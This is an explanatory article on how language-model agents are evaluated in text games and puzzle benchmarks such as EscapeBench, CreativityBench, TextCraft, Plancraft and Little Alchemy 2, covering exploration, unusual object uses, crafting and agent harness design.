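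In a ScienceWorld task about freezing lead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened the kitchen freezer before it had found any lead. Cui and colleagues labelled this by hand as a reasoning failure because a freezer is an unlikely place to find lead. But the agent had to freeze the lead once it found it, so checking the freezer could also have been a reasonable way to prepare.

In *Zork I*, Claude 3.5 Haiku typed "pray" and got the reply, "If you pray enough, your prayers may be answered." The model went on praying for 36 steps. That is clearly too many, but the reply gave the model a reason to try again, and there is no rule for deciding which prayer was the first mistake.

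*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* builds worlds to address this problem. Each has a grid map that the agent sees only in part and a dependency graph of tasks that it has to discover. The designers can adjust how the program generates the maps. General knowledge is of little use on a generated map, so the log should contain most of what the agent could know about it. This would be much harder to arrange in EscapeBench, where the agent is expected to know general facts, such as that soap is slippery.

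### Making agents try something new

Gurjar and colleagues found that raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses each token, made agents perform worse. In TextWorld, Llama 3.1 8B scored 39% at temperature 0, 31% at 0.7, 14% at 1 and 0% at 1.5. A higher temperature changes individual tokens, so instead of exploring, the agent can end up rewording the same action or giving a command that makes no sense.

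Their method, DORA Explorer, adds variety between whole actions instead and requires no training. At each step, it works as follows:

1. The model decides whether to explore. If not, it gives its most likely command as usual.
2. If it explores, it lists 20 possible commands together, and the program removes those that the agent has already used in response to the same text.
3. The program scores each remaining command a by the formula s(a) = 0.8μ − 0.2σ². Here μ is the average log-probability that the model gives to the command's tokens and σ² is the variance, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A command scores well if the model finds all of it plausible.
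4. The program picks a command at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λs(a)). The model chooses λ, which sets how strongly the program favours high scores.

Suppose only two commands are left, with scores of 0.8 and 0.4. If λ is 0, each has a 50% chance. If λ is 5, the higher-scoring one is e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the other, so it has an 88% chance.

The table compares Llama 3.1 8B under a plain prompt and with DORA.

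| Environment | Loops, plain prompt | Loops, DORA | Score, plain prompt | Score, DORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 612 | 185 | 40.7% | 50.2% |
| ScienceWorld | 2,551 | 1,234 | 15.5% | 16.9% |
| ALFWorld | 811 | 111 | 0.0% | 2.8% |

In TextWorld, the agent also escaped 19.5% of its loops within three steps, up from 0.5%. Some of the reduction in loops comes directly from step 2, because the program removes exactly the repetitions that Gurjar and colleagues count. The scores are better evidence that the method helps, and they improved much less. The 2.8% in ALFWorld is one completed chore in 36 attempts (12 chores, three attempts each).

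DORA had the highest TextWorld score for all four models in the main comparison, but in Jericho another prompting method always scored at least slightly higher. Reducing loops helps little if a model can't solve the puzzles it finds. DORA also needs the model's token probabilities, so it doesn't work with most commercial models.

*Actions Should Earn Their Credit* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, November 2026) deals with repetition from one attempt to the next. Its agent plays the same game many times and keeps a memory of which actions led to points. Such a memory can cause repetition. If opening the first door always earns ten points, the agent learns to open it every time and may never look for the second.

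The EARN method therefore gives less credit for reaching a score that the agent has already reached repeatedly. Suppose four actions led to a gain. If the gain only brings the agent back to an old score, the actions might receive credits of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, with the most for the action that scored. If the gain takes the agent past the old score, they might receive 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. In later attempts, these credits raise or lower the probabilities of the commands the model suggests. In the last four attempts, the agent also replays its best stored route as long as the situation matches.

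Sun and colleagues tested EARN on Jericho, ScienceWorld and the survival game Crafter, using a version of Gemma 4 31B. EARN had the best or joint-best average score over the last four attempts in 31 of 33 settings. With 30 attempts of 30 steps each, it averaged 4.0 points in *Zork III*, compared with 2.5 for the next best method, and 20.8 in another Jericho game, *ZTUU*, compared with 6.3.

Those averages depend on remembering as well as exploring. Removing either the replay or the credits for a whole sequence of actions lowered the *ZTUU* score to 12.0. In the last four attempts at the Jericho games, the agent followed its stored route for roughly four-fifths of its actions, without querying the model for new suggestions. More practice did not always help. The *ZTUU* score was 27.0 with 50 attempts of 50 steps, but 19.5 with 70 attempts of 70 steps.

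EARN's scores are not comparable with those in TALES, because its agent can use information about the available actions and earlier attempts. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the closest earlier method, likewise tells the model to choose only from a supplied list of commands. Its prompt also instructs the agent to explore every new location thoroughly before leaving, but the agent still averaged 0 points in *ZTUU* over the last four of 50 attempts.

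## Can agents find an unfamiliar use for a familiar object?

Language models can often suggest an unusual but workable use for an everyday object. They do much worse when only one use counts as correct, as in EscapeBench and a larger test, CreativityBench. Low scores could mean that models lack ideas, or that they have reasonable ideas that differ from the accepted answer.

### Affordances and functional fixedness

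Because an affordance depends on physical properties, different objects can share one. Candle wax would free the rusty zipper as well as soap does. Often only one part of an object provides the affordance. A key can cut packing tape with its serrated edge, but not with its handle. An affordance can also depend on conditions. A glass lens cuts tape only after someone breaks it, and it will not cut anything harder than glass.

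Functional fixedness is the tendency to see an object only in terms of its usual function, such as seeing a chair only as a seat. *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) takes the idea from a 1945 work by the psychologist Karl Duncker. In EscapeBench's gear puzzle, a player with functional fixedness would see the leather belt only as clothing and never think of using it to link two gears.

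*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experts as especially prone to relying on familiar solutions and suggests a parallel in language models. A model chooses each word based on the text so far, so its first idea can narrow the ones that follow. An agent that first describes chalk as something to draw with may then think only about hidden messages.

### What the models proposed

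Qian and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B objects from EscapeBench and compared the models' ideas with the games' solutions.

| Objects | GPT-4o's ideas | Llama's ideas | What the game required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soap | Make a surface slippery, clean something to reveal a clue, or make bubbles to test for air currents | Make a surface slippery to slide a heavy object, or write a message that shows when wet | Rub it on a handbag's rusty zipper |
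| Pestle, chalk, tape and a dirty mirror | Draw on the mirror with the chalk, clean it with the pestle, and hold loose pieces with the tape | Scrape the mirror clean with the pestle, draw a pattern on it, and reflect light with it | Grind the chalk with the pestle, dust the mirror with the powder, and lift a fingerprint with the tape |
| Iron weight, chain and big brush | Join all three to reach distant objects | Sweep with the brush, break things with the weight, and trigger a lock with the chain | Join all three and drop them down a pipe to clear a blockage |

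Both models noticed that soap is slippery, which is the property the puzzle depends on. The published case lists the soap but not the handbag, so a person who knew only about the soap would probably not have mentioned a zipper either. GPT-4o also joined the weight, chain and brush as the game required, but it had no blocked pipe to use them on. In both cases, the models may have lacked information about the problem rather than the ability to imagine new uses for the objects.

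The chalk is better evidence of functional fixedness, because both models used it only for drawing. The pestle is evidence against it, because the solution needs its ordinary use, grinding, and both models gave it an unusual one. The case also leaves out the safe that opens with a fingerprint, which might have made a model think of dusting for prints. A few examples from two 2024 models cannot show how common these failures are.

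### Creativity or agreement with the designer?

Qian and colleagues call EscapeBench a creativity test on the basis of Sternberg's theory, which treats creativity as a separate part of intelligence. They argue that models mainly memorize which tool goes with which task. If a puzzle requires a use that is rare in the training text, a model has to work out that use from the object's properties.

The fixed rules of a game also make creativity easier to measure. A creative idea is usually defined as both new and useful. Far-fetched ideas are easy to produce, but the game automatically checks whether they are useful, such as whether the soap opens the handbag.

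Tian and colleagues follow the psychologist J. P. Guilford in distinguishing divergent thinking, which produces many possible ideas, from convergent thinking, which narrows them down to one that achieves the goal. One argument against EscapeBench is that it gives credit only for the end of this process. An agent could think of ten good ways to free a zipper and get no credit if the designers chose an eleventh.

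The game can also mislead an agent that has the right idea. Suppose the agent finds the handbag while carrying the rag soaked in engine oil from the van game. Oil would free the zipper too, but if the handbag's entry lists only soap, the program reports a failure. The agent might reasonably conclude that lubrication is the wrong approach and never try the soap. It would then need a hint, which would count as a lack of creativity.

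The hint counts cannot show how often this happens, because the program records sensible alternatives and hopeless attempts the same way. Researchers could find out by asking people to mark which rejected actions would work in a real room. Qian and colleagues do not report such a check.

The human results show that the designers' solutions are not arbitrary. People needed about half as many hints as the best model, although the same tools worked for both. But most of these people already knew escape games, so their advantage may come partly from having learned what designers tend to do, such as giving most objects a purpose, rather than from creativity.

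Sternberg's theory alone also cannot establish that EscapeBench measures a separate ability. If EscapeBench did, some models that do well on analytical tests should do poorly on it, and vice versa, but the large commercial models led on EscapeBench as they did on other tests. The same generation of models makes a very different impression on tests that accept many answers. Qian and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 ranked in the top 1% of people for fluency and originality on the Torrance tests, a standard measure of creativity.

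### MacGyver accepts any workable answer

The earlier MacGyver dataset avoids the single-solution problem by having people judge the answers. In one problem, the player wants to heat leftover pizza in a hotel room with no microwave. The available objects include an iron, a kettle, foil and a hairdryer, and the iron must not touch the pizza. GPT-4 suggested wrapping the pizza in foil and heating it with steam from the kettle, while a person suggested ironing the foil-wrapped pizza. Both answers count as solutions, although the second is more efficient.

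Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 write the problems in three rounds. The first draft had an easy solution, the second added a detail that ruled it out, and the third added distracting objects. Three people then checked each problem. The final set has 1,683 problems, 1,306 solvable and 377 unsolvable. About 82% of the solvable ones require an unusual use of an object.

A randomly chosen human answer was right 65% of the time on a sample of 323 problems, while most 2023 models were right 35% to 42% of the time. But much of the human advantage came from recognizing when a problem had no solution, which GPT-4 rarely did. When Tian and colleagues collected several answers per problem, people were slightly worse than GPT-4 at producing a workable solution, perhaps because of functional fixedness.

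Tian and colleagues analysed 200 of GPT-4's unworkable solutions and found that 42% used a tool in a physically impossible way, such as stapling duct tape to broken glasses. Human judging is slow and expensive, but automatic measures that compare an answer's wording with a reference solution were a very poor substitute. Their scores had correlations of only 0.07 to 0.12 with human judgements.

### How CreativityBench builds a task

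Cheng Qian, who led the work on EscapeBench, also led *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test of unusual uses. Each task again has one accepted answer, so that a program can do the marking. The answers come from a database that GPT-5.2 wrote under human supervision.

The database covers eight household settings, such as a kitchen and a garage. GPT-5.2 divided each object into parts and described each part's physical properties and present state. It then wrote six uses for each part, one ordinary and five unusual. Each use has four elements:

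f = (a, C_u, C_e, C_r).

Here a is the action, C_u is what someone must first do to the object, C_e is what the surroundings must provide, and C_r is what must be true of the thing acted on. For the glass lens, a is cutting, C_u is breaking the lens, C_e is empty, and C_r is that the thing being cut must be fairly thin and no harder than glass.

The database has 3,816 objects, 26,238 parts and 157,427 uses. Qian and colleagues sampled only 400 objects, 50 for each setting, so most of the 3,816 are variants. For example, an empty vacuum-cleaner bag and a full one count as separate objects because the empty one can store things and the full one can serve as a cushion.

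Each task starts from a use and works backwards:

1. The program picks a use of a particular part, such as applying a little moisture to a surface.
2. GPT-5.2 writes a problem that this use would solve, without naming the object. For example, someone wants to treat a small stain on a jacket but has no spray bottle or wet cloth.
3. GPT-5.2 compares the chosen part with other parts of the same object. If another part would do the job better, the program picks a new use.
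4. GPT-5.2 makes the same comparison with other objects, and the program leaves out any that might be better.
5. The program adds 3, 6, 9 or 12 of the remaining objects as distractors.

This produced 14,280 tasks, but probably far fewer distinct problems. The published settings specify two tasks per problem for each combination of distractor count (four values) and similarity between the distractors and the answer (three levels), which makes 24 tasks per problem. If the program made all 24 for every problem, there are 595 problems.

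### Right object, wrong part

The model receives the problem and a full description of every object, then names an object and one of its parts and explains how to use them. Qian and colleagues report how often it chose the accepted object and how often it also chose the accepted part.

| Player | Right object | Right object and part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 24.8% |
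| Llama 3 70B | 55.3% | 21.5% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 52.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 48.6% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.9% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57.2% | 11.9% |
| Average of the models | 51.5% | 19.1% |
| People (100 tasks) | 45.0% | 14.6% |

These scores are well above chance. With 4 to 13 objects per task and about seven parts per object, an agent choosing at random would pick the right object about 14% of the time and the right part about 2%.

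Larger models did better within each family, but the gains shrank as size increased. Going from 4 to 14 billion parameters added six percentage points for Qwen3, while going from 14 to 32 billion added only one. Models also did worse when the accepted use was rare or unnatural. Distractors with similar uses made the tasks easier, perhaps because a model that finds several absorbent objects in one room can guess that the problem involves moisture.

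The most surprising result is that Qwen3-32B beat GPT-5.2, a stronger general model, by almost eight points. The gap is too large to be due to chance, even if there are only 595 distinct problems. Qian and colleagues conclude that reasoning well and discovering unusual uses are separate abilities, but this depends on whether the accepted answers are the best ones.

### Are the rejected answers wrong?

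People agreed with the accepted answers less often than nine of the ten models did, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure whether people scored above or below the weaker models. Qian and colleagues attribute the low human score to the amount of reading. An average object comes with about 108 properties, so a task with 13 objects has about 1,400. Reading that many is tiring and very different from looking around a kitchen. But reading load cannot fully explain why people rated the argument for the accepted answer only 3.6 out of 5 for persuasiveness when they read it afterwards.

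During construction, GPT-5.2 rated each accepted use at least as good as its rivals, but when it had to choose a use itself, it picked the same object and part only 18% of the time. One possible reason is that during construction it was told which answer to defend and compared that answer with one rival at a time.

A second model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rated how practical the proposed actions were from 1 to 5. These ratings suggest that many of GPT-5.2's rejected answers would work.

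| Choice | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Right object and part | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Right object, wrong part | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Wrong object | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Average, weighted by frequency | 4.1 | 2.8 |

GPT-5.2's suggestions were rated almost as practical when its chosen object differed from the accepted answer as when it matched. Under MacGyver's rule, which accepts any workable solution, GPT-5.2 might well have beaten Qwen3-32B. The ratings do not prove this, because they come from a language model, which may favour clear and detailed explanations.

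Qian and colleagues offer evidence that the accepted answers are better. In direct comparisons, Gemini preferred them to the models' rejected answers more than 95% of the time. But Gemini had read GPT-5.2's reasons for preferring the accepted answer. The lowest rating Gemini could give still described the rejected answer as "somewhat reasonable", so even this rating did not mean that the idea would fail.

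A separate analysis found that the most common reason for rejection was physical, such as the object having the wrong shape or material. This is the strongest evidence that the models make real mistakes, and it matches the errors in MacGyver. However, this evidence still depends on the answer key, because the analysis sorted the reasons given in the same comparisons.

The filter also makes the test less about creativity. When GPT-5.2 compared two uses, it considered how accessible, safe and common each was, and how willing people would be to try it. Preferring the more common use works against novelty, though it is sensible in daily life. The program also drew roughly equal numbers of tasks from the ordinary uses and each of the five levels of unusual ones, so in about one task in six the accepted answer is the part's ordinary use.

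Qian and colleagues say they chose to accept a single answer to make measurement clear, and they do not claim that real problems have only one solution. They also checked 0.1% of the generated task data by hand, which would be about 14 finished tasks, and report that 98% passed. The test can show how well models match a detailed answer key, but the 19% figure probably understates how often they find a use that works, especially for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 is the newest model in the test, but it is much older than GPT-6 Astra, which leads in the Jericho games.

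### Does more reasoning or exploration help?

Qian and colleagues also ran a tenth of the tasks in two other ways. In one, the model had to follow a set order of reasoning, from the task to the objects' properties and then to their uses. In the other, the interactive mode, it had to request object descriptions one at a time. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the model chose the right object and part.

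| Model | Standard | Set order of reasoning | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24.9 | 25.9 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.4 | 23.9 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.5 | 23.0 | 4.7 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 19.3 | 23.2 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.2 | 14.0 | 8.3 |

Telling the models to reason in a set order helped Llama and Ministral a little and made almost no difference to the others. The standard instructions already ask the model to reason before answering, so the comparison shows only that prescribing the steps adds little, not that reasoning is useless. In MacGyver, by contrast, asking GPT-4 to list each object's possible uses before solving the problem raised its share of efficient solutions by 6.5 percentage points.

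Every model did much worse in the interactive mode, which is closer to an escape room because the agent has to decide what to examine. GPT-5.2 took an average of 2.6 turns per task. It had looked at the object's description in only 30% of the cases where it gave the accepted answer, so it must often have guessed from limited information. Qian and colleagues blame the low scores on models settling too early on one object.

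That explanation fits GPT-5.2 better than Llama, which took 7.9 turns on average. In 68% of the tasks where Llama chose the wrong object, it had examined the right one and found the relevant description, so more exploration alone would not have been enough.

### Learning unusual uses

A follow-up test replaces most of the text with pictures. In *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) show the model a room and let it ask for a closer view of an object or part before answering. The 333 test tasks come from the same database, and each has one accepted object and part. Even the strongest models scored below 25%, and GPT-5.4 did worse than some of the Qwen models.

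Qian and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL models on 868 other tasks. The training examples showed how to inspect objects systematically and reject uses that the pictures did not support. In the best case, the training more than doubled the model's score.

The trained models may have become better at finding unusual uses in general. They may also have learned which answers GPT-5.2 tends to rate as good, since the training and test tasks share a database. Testing the trained models on MacGyver problems, with human judges who accept any solution that works, would help separate these explanations.

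## Can agents combine things into new ones?

Agents craft well when they have the recipes, even if the product takes several stages. Their results are more mixed when they must discover the recipes by trial and error. In EscapeBench, where crafting is a different task again, it was one of the two actions for which 2024 models most often needed a hint, relative to how often the games required each action.

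| Task | What the agent has at the start | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with known recipes | The recipes, or a way to look them up | Making a stone wall in a text version of Minecraft |
| Discovering recipes | A few ingredients and no recipes | Combining water and fire to see what happens |
| Inferring a single combination | Descriptions of the objects in its bag | Grinding chalk with a pestle to dust for fingerprints |

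### A recipe tree with quantities

*TextCraft*, a text version of the crafting system in the video game Minecraft, gives the agent a goal and a list of recipes. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) reproduces one game in which the goal is an andesite wall (andesite and diorite are kinds of rock). The list has 13 recipes, and the agent needs three of them:

- 6 andesite make 6 andesite walls.
- 1 diorite and 1 cobblestone make 2 andesite.
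- 2 quartz and 2 cobblestone make 2 diorite.

These recipes form a tree, with the wall at the top and the raw materials at the bottom. To find out how much to collect, the agent has to work down from the top. If it needs q units of an item and each round of crafting makes y units, it needs q/y rounds, rounded up.

| Product | Needed | Made per round | Rounds | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andesite wall | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 andesite |
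| Andesite | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 diorite, 3 cobblestone |
| Diorite | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 quartz, 4 cobblestone |

The agent therefore needs 4 quartz and 7 cobblestone, and will have one diorite left over. If one command can fetch any quantity, the job takes eight actions, two to fetch the materials and six to craft.

Cobblestone appears at two levels of the tree, so it is easy to miscount. An agent that collects only the four needed for the diorite will have none left for the andesite. Where supplies are limited, an agent could also make the game unwinnable by using six cobblestones for a cobblestone wall, another recipe on the list.

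Shared ingredients also mean that an agent can't always plan each product separately. Suppose it has to make one granite as well as the wall, and the granite takes one diorite and one quartz. If the agent plans them separately, it makes two rounds of diorite for the wall and a third for the granite. But together they need only four diorite, which two rounds produce.

### TextCraft: from 19% to 94%

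*ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) introduced TextCraft to test a method for breaking tasks into parts. The agent can fetch an object, craft one or check what it holds. The prompt supplies the Minecraft recipes it needs, along with some irrelevant ones, so the agent doesn't have to know them beforehand. It still needs some knowledge of language, because a recipe may allow any item in a category. A beehive takes planks, for example, and the agent has to realize that oak planks will do.

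OpenAI's GPT-3.5, reasoning before each action, completed 19% of the 200 test tasks. The ADaPT method raised this to 52%. With ADaPT, the model first tries the whole task. If it reports failure, it writes a short plan, tries each part, and further splits any part that fails.

Prasad and colleagues analysed trees of two depths. Success rose from 27% to 78% on those with two levels and from 2% to 39% on those with three. These successes account for all of the overall 52%, so the method apparently solved none of the 11 tasks with four levels. *THREAD* (2024), a later method that also splits problems recursively, reached 93.5% with GPT-3.5. Evidently, the model could carry out the individual steps and mainly had difficulty organizing them.

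Stronger models need less help. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) gives scores on 100 TextCraft tasks, and its percentages imply the number of tasks at each depth.

| Model | 1 level (31 tasks) | 2 levels (41) | 3 levels (25) | 4 levels (3) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 84% | 33% | 94% |
| OpenAI o3 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 0% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 84% | 0% | 93% |
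| GPT-4o | 100% | 88% | 64% | 0% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on the game | 100% | 98% | 76% | 33% | 91% |

The deepest level has only three tasks, too few to support *AgentGym-RL*'s description of them as nearly insurmountable. At three levels, six models, including the top three in the table, solved exactly 21 of the 25 tasks, and none solved more. Such different models would be unlikely to get the same score by chance. The other four tasks may contain errors or take more turns than the test allows. *Agent-Omit* (2026) raises the limit to 20 turns because complex recipes take many actions.

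TextCraft is therefore of little use for comparing strong models, but it is still useful for comparing ways of training weaker ones, as in *ReSAIL* (2026), where agents learn from their own earlier attempts. A strategy game for language models, also called *TextCraft* (2026), is unrelated.

### Plancraft and its impossible tasks

*Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) makes the crafting more detailed. The agent has a fixed stock of materials and has to place them in the right squares of a three-by-three grid. To make a green bed, for instance, it smelts a cactus into green dye, moves the dye and a white bed into the grid, and takes out the result. The prompt doesn't list the 634 recipes, so the agent has to remember them or, in some versions of the test, look them up with a search function. It has 30 steps to complete the task.

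About one task in six is impossible, because the designers removed a necessary material. In some versions, the agent can declare a task impossible, which ends the attempt. The table shows the percentage of solvable tasks that each model completed as Dagan and colleagues added one option after another. The last column is an F1 score, which combines the share of "impossible" verdicts that were right with the share of impossible tasks that the model identified. A perfect score is 1.

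| Model | Basic actions | Plus written reasoning | Plus recipe search | Plus "impossible" | F1 for "impossible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 26% | 67% | 65% | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12% | 20% | 52% | 48% | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 30B | 27% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7% | 10% | 23% | 20% | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 6% | 22% | 12% | 0.32 |

Recipe search helped every model, and it helped Llama 70B most, so much of that model's trouble was in knowing the recipes, including where each ingredient goes. Llama 70B also had trouble planning, since it completed only 31% of the hardest tasks even with perfect recipe search.

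The option to give up made every model complete fewer solvable tasks, and Llama 8B lost almost half of its successes. The F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because 20 of the 117 tasks Dagan and colleagues used are impossible, and an agent that declared every task impossible would score 0.29. Llama 8B scored barely higher.

Recognizing an impossible task is hard because the agent has to rule out every way to make the product, whereas solving a task takes only one that works. In the andesite game, an agent limited to six cobblestones would have every kind of ingredient but too little cobblestone for the wall, and it would have to do the full count to find out. The agent also has to know the recipes, and without the search function, Llama 70B's F1 score was only 0.45.

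*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) later tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on Plancraft. Working alone, the models completed an average of 57% of tasks, and the three Claude models averaged 68%. This suggests Plancraft was still far from solved, though the models and tasks differ too much from those in earlier tests to measure progress.

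Teams of agents did much worse, with average scores of 17% to 35%, depending on how the team worked together. Kim, Gu and colleagues attribute this to the fixed order of the steps, which leaves little for teammates to do in parallel. A single agent can make a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing six diorite and crafting. In one team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked a stock that everyone could already see, and a third did the crafting. The teams also shared one budget, so each member had fewer turns, which may explain part of the drop in scores. *Agents that Matter* (2026) also uses Plancraft to study teams, with separate agents for moving and smelting.

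### Discovering recipes in Little Alchemy 2

In the computer game *Little Alchemy 2*, the player starts with water, fire, earth and air, and combines two elements at a time. Water and fire make steam, which the player can use in further combinations. The game has 720 elements and 259,560 possible pairs, of which 3,452 (1.3%) produce something. All ten pairs of the starting elements work, but the success rate falls as the player collects more elements.

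*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared four models with 29,493 people who had played the game. Each model had 500 trials, and at every trial it saw the rules, its current elements and the results of its earlier trials.

| Player | Average number of elements discovered |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 177 |
| People | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
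| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |

DeepSeek-R1, which like o1 reasons at length before answering, came close to the human level in an additional test.

The comparison is unfair to people, because 90% of them stopped before 500 trials and the average was about 159. GPT-4o found fewer elements than people did despite having about three times as many trials. With equal numbers of trials, o1's lead over people would probably be smaller.

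To find out how players choose, Pan and colleagues calculated two values for each element. The first is uncertainty, which is high for elements that the player has rarely used:

U = √(log T / (t + 1)),

where T is the number of trials so far and t is the number of times the player has chosen the element. After 100 trials, an element the player has never used has a value of 2.1 (with natural logarithms), and one used nine times has a value of 0.7.

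The other value is empowerment, which measures how much an element is likely to lead to. The element "human" leads to 83 new elements, while "alien" leads to one. The empowerment of a pair is

E(pair) = P(the pair works) × Σ P(result is i) × E(i).

Suppose a pair has a 50% chance of working. If it works, it has a 1/4 chance of making an element worth 80 and a 3/4 chance of making one worth 4. The pair's expected value is 0.5 × (20 + 3) = 11.5, so it is a better choice than a pair certain to make an element worth 4.

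People's choices reflected both uncertainty and empowerment. GPT-4o and the Llama models mostly followed uncertainty and gave empowerment almost no weight, while o1 gave it more weight than people did. Raising the temperature made the models try more new pairs, but most of these failed. Adding advice on strategy to GPT-4o's prompt did not significantly improve its performance.

### Do the models think too fast?

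Pan and colleagues looked for an explanation inside Llama 3.1 70B, which processes text through 80 layers in sequence. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that separates a model's internal activity into simpler components. The component that best matched uncertainty was in layer 2, and the one that best predicted the model's choice was in layer 1. The component that best matched empowerment was much later, in layer 72. Pan and colleagues conclude that the model thinks too fast, in the sense that it settles on a choice before it has processed empowerment.

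One of the paper's experiments counts against this. Switching off the empowerment component made the model's choices reflect empowerment even less, so information in layer 72 must still have been able to affect the choice. A component in layer 1 can predict a choice without determining it, since all the later layers also contribute to the answer. The evidence also comes only from Llama models, so it can't show what o1 does differently.

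The success of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 supports a simpler version of the idea, that writing out the reasoning before choosing helps. A published record shows DeepSeek-R1 doing this at trial 200. It reviewed its failures, identified "city" and "water" as an untried pair, and suggested that they might make a port or harbour, but the combination failed.

Another possible explanation for o1's score is that it learned some of the game's recipes in training, since lists of them are easy to find online. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it didn't know whether its city and water idea was in the game, which suggests it was guessing rather than recalling a recipe, but this is one trial by a different model. All the models in the study are now old, so the results can't show how well current models discover recipes.

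### Why does crafting need so many hints?

In EscapeBench, agents used the most hints in total for applying a tool to an item, but the most hints per key step for crafting and typed input. Qian and colleagues attribute the high rate for crafting to the creativity it requires.

That explanation fits the chalk and the pestle, but less so the weight, chain and brush, because GPT-4o did suggest joining them when given only those three objects. In a real game, it would first have to come up with the idea of combining them.

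Crafting is also an unusual action, and an agent may forget to consider it. A locked safe suggests trying a key, but two tools in a bag are a less obvious cue to combine them. The agent may also have no reason to craft something until it finds a use for the product. Because hints follow a fixed order, some crafting hints may go to agents that are stuck on something else.

The agent's ten-step memory explains failures with typed input better than failures at crafting, because the ingredients in the bag stay in view while a code can drop out of the record. But the agent can still forget which pairs have already failed, or why it needs the product, for example when it saw the dirty mirror thirty steps earlier.

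An experiment with two additions to the agent gives some idea of how much forgetting matters. One keeps a list of unsolved problems and failed attempts, and the other makes the model suggest uses for its tools before acting. On the normal versions of the games, GPT-4o needed 9.8 hints with neither, 6.8 with the list, 7.2 with the suggestions and 5.0 with both. The list helped at least as much as the suggestions, so lack of creativity can't be the whole problem. Qian and colleagues don't divide these results by type of action, so it's unclear why the agent needed hints for crafting. Giving the agent its full history would help show whether forgetting is the main cause. If it is, the agent should need fewer hints for both input and crafting.

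### What each kind of crafting can show

A high score in TextCraft shows that an agent can keep track of quantities and steps, which doesn't require general intelligence. *SCOPE* (2025) trained a planner with 11 million parameters, tiny by language-model standards, on simulated TextCraft games. With subgoals designed by hand, it completed 58% of its tasks, the same share as GPT-4o with the ADaPT method. Dagan and colleagues' planner for Plancraft is an ordinary search program with no language model.

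Knowing Minecraft helps an agent in Plancraft when it can't look up the recipes, but would mislead it if the designers changed them. If andesite required granite instead of diorite, an agent relying on memory would still try to combine diorite and cobblestone, and fail. In TextCraft, it could avoid this mistake by reading the recipe list, and *ReSAIL* prompts the agent to use only recipes it has been shown. Comparing scores on original and altered recipes would show how much an agent depends on memory.

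In *Little Alchemy 2*, some prior knowledge is part of the skill. A player who knows what a plough is can guess that metal and earth make one. Replacing all the names with nonsense words would make memorized recipes useless, but it would also rule out sensible guesses and leave the player with little except trial and error. A fairer test would keep the familiar names and invent new recipes that still make sense.

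To combine objects in an escape room, an agent needs to know how materials behave, for instance that chalk crumbles and that fine powder sticks to a fingerprint. A list of Minecraft recipes is of little use there because a combination may occur only once. EscapeBench can test whether an agent applies its knowledge of materials without being told which objects to consider. For a clear result, researchers would need to record whether the agent had already seen what the new object was for, and whether it had tried the combination before receiving a hint.

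## How much of a score comes from the software around the model?

GPT-4o needed an average of 10.3 hints per EscapeBench game when run in a basic agent, and 5.0 after Qian and colleagues changed the harness, the software around the model. Anthropic writes that evaluating an agent measures "the harness and the model working together".

Five parts of a harness can change a score. The table shows how two environments handle them.

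| Part | EscapeBench's basic agent | TALES |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Explains the five actions, with examples | Asks for the highest score and one short command at a time, and suggests typing "help" |
| Memory | The last ten steps | The whole 100-step run |
| Added reasoning modules | None | None |
| Information supplied | Lists of objects and scenes within reach, and a hint after 50 steps without progress | Nothing beyond the game's own text |
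| Action format | A fixed form, such as apply(key, safe) | Free text, or a function for some Claude models |

The basic EscapeBench agent also loses its reasoning, because its ten-step record leaves out the thinking behind each action. If the model works out that a key needs oil but does something else first, it has to work that out again.

### How EscapeAgent works

Qian and colleagues call their improved agent EscapeAgent. It adds two modules, each of which calls the same model with a separate prompt.

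The Reflection module runs after every action except a move. It keeps a list of unsolved tasks, each with a name, a target item and the attempts that have failed. After reading the latest reply, the model can add a task, update one with a new failure, delete a finished one or leave the list alone.

The Foresight module runs when the agent collects a tool or adds a task. For a new tool, the model checks whether it could be applied to any open task or combined with any other tool in the bag. For a new task, the model checks whether using a tool from the bag, simply clicking or typing in a code might work. It can propose several actions or none.

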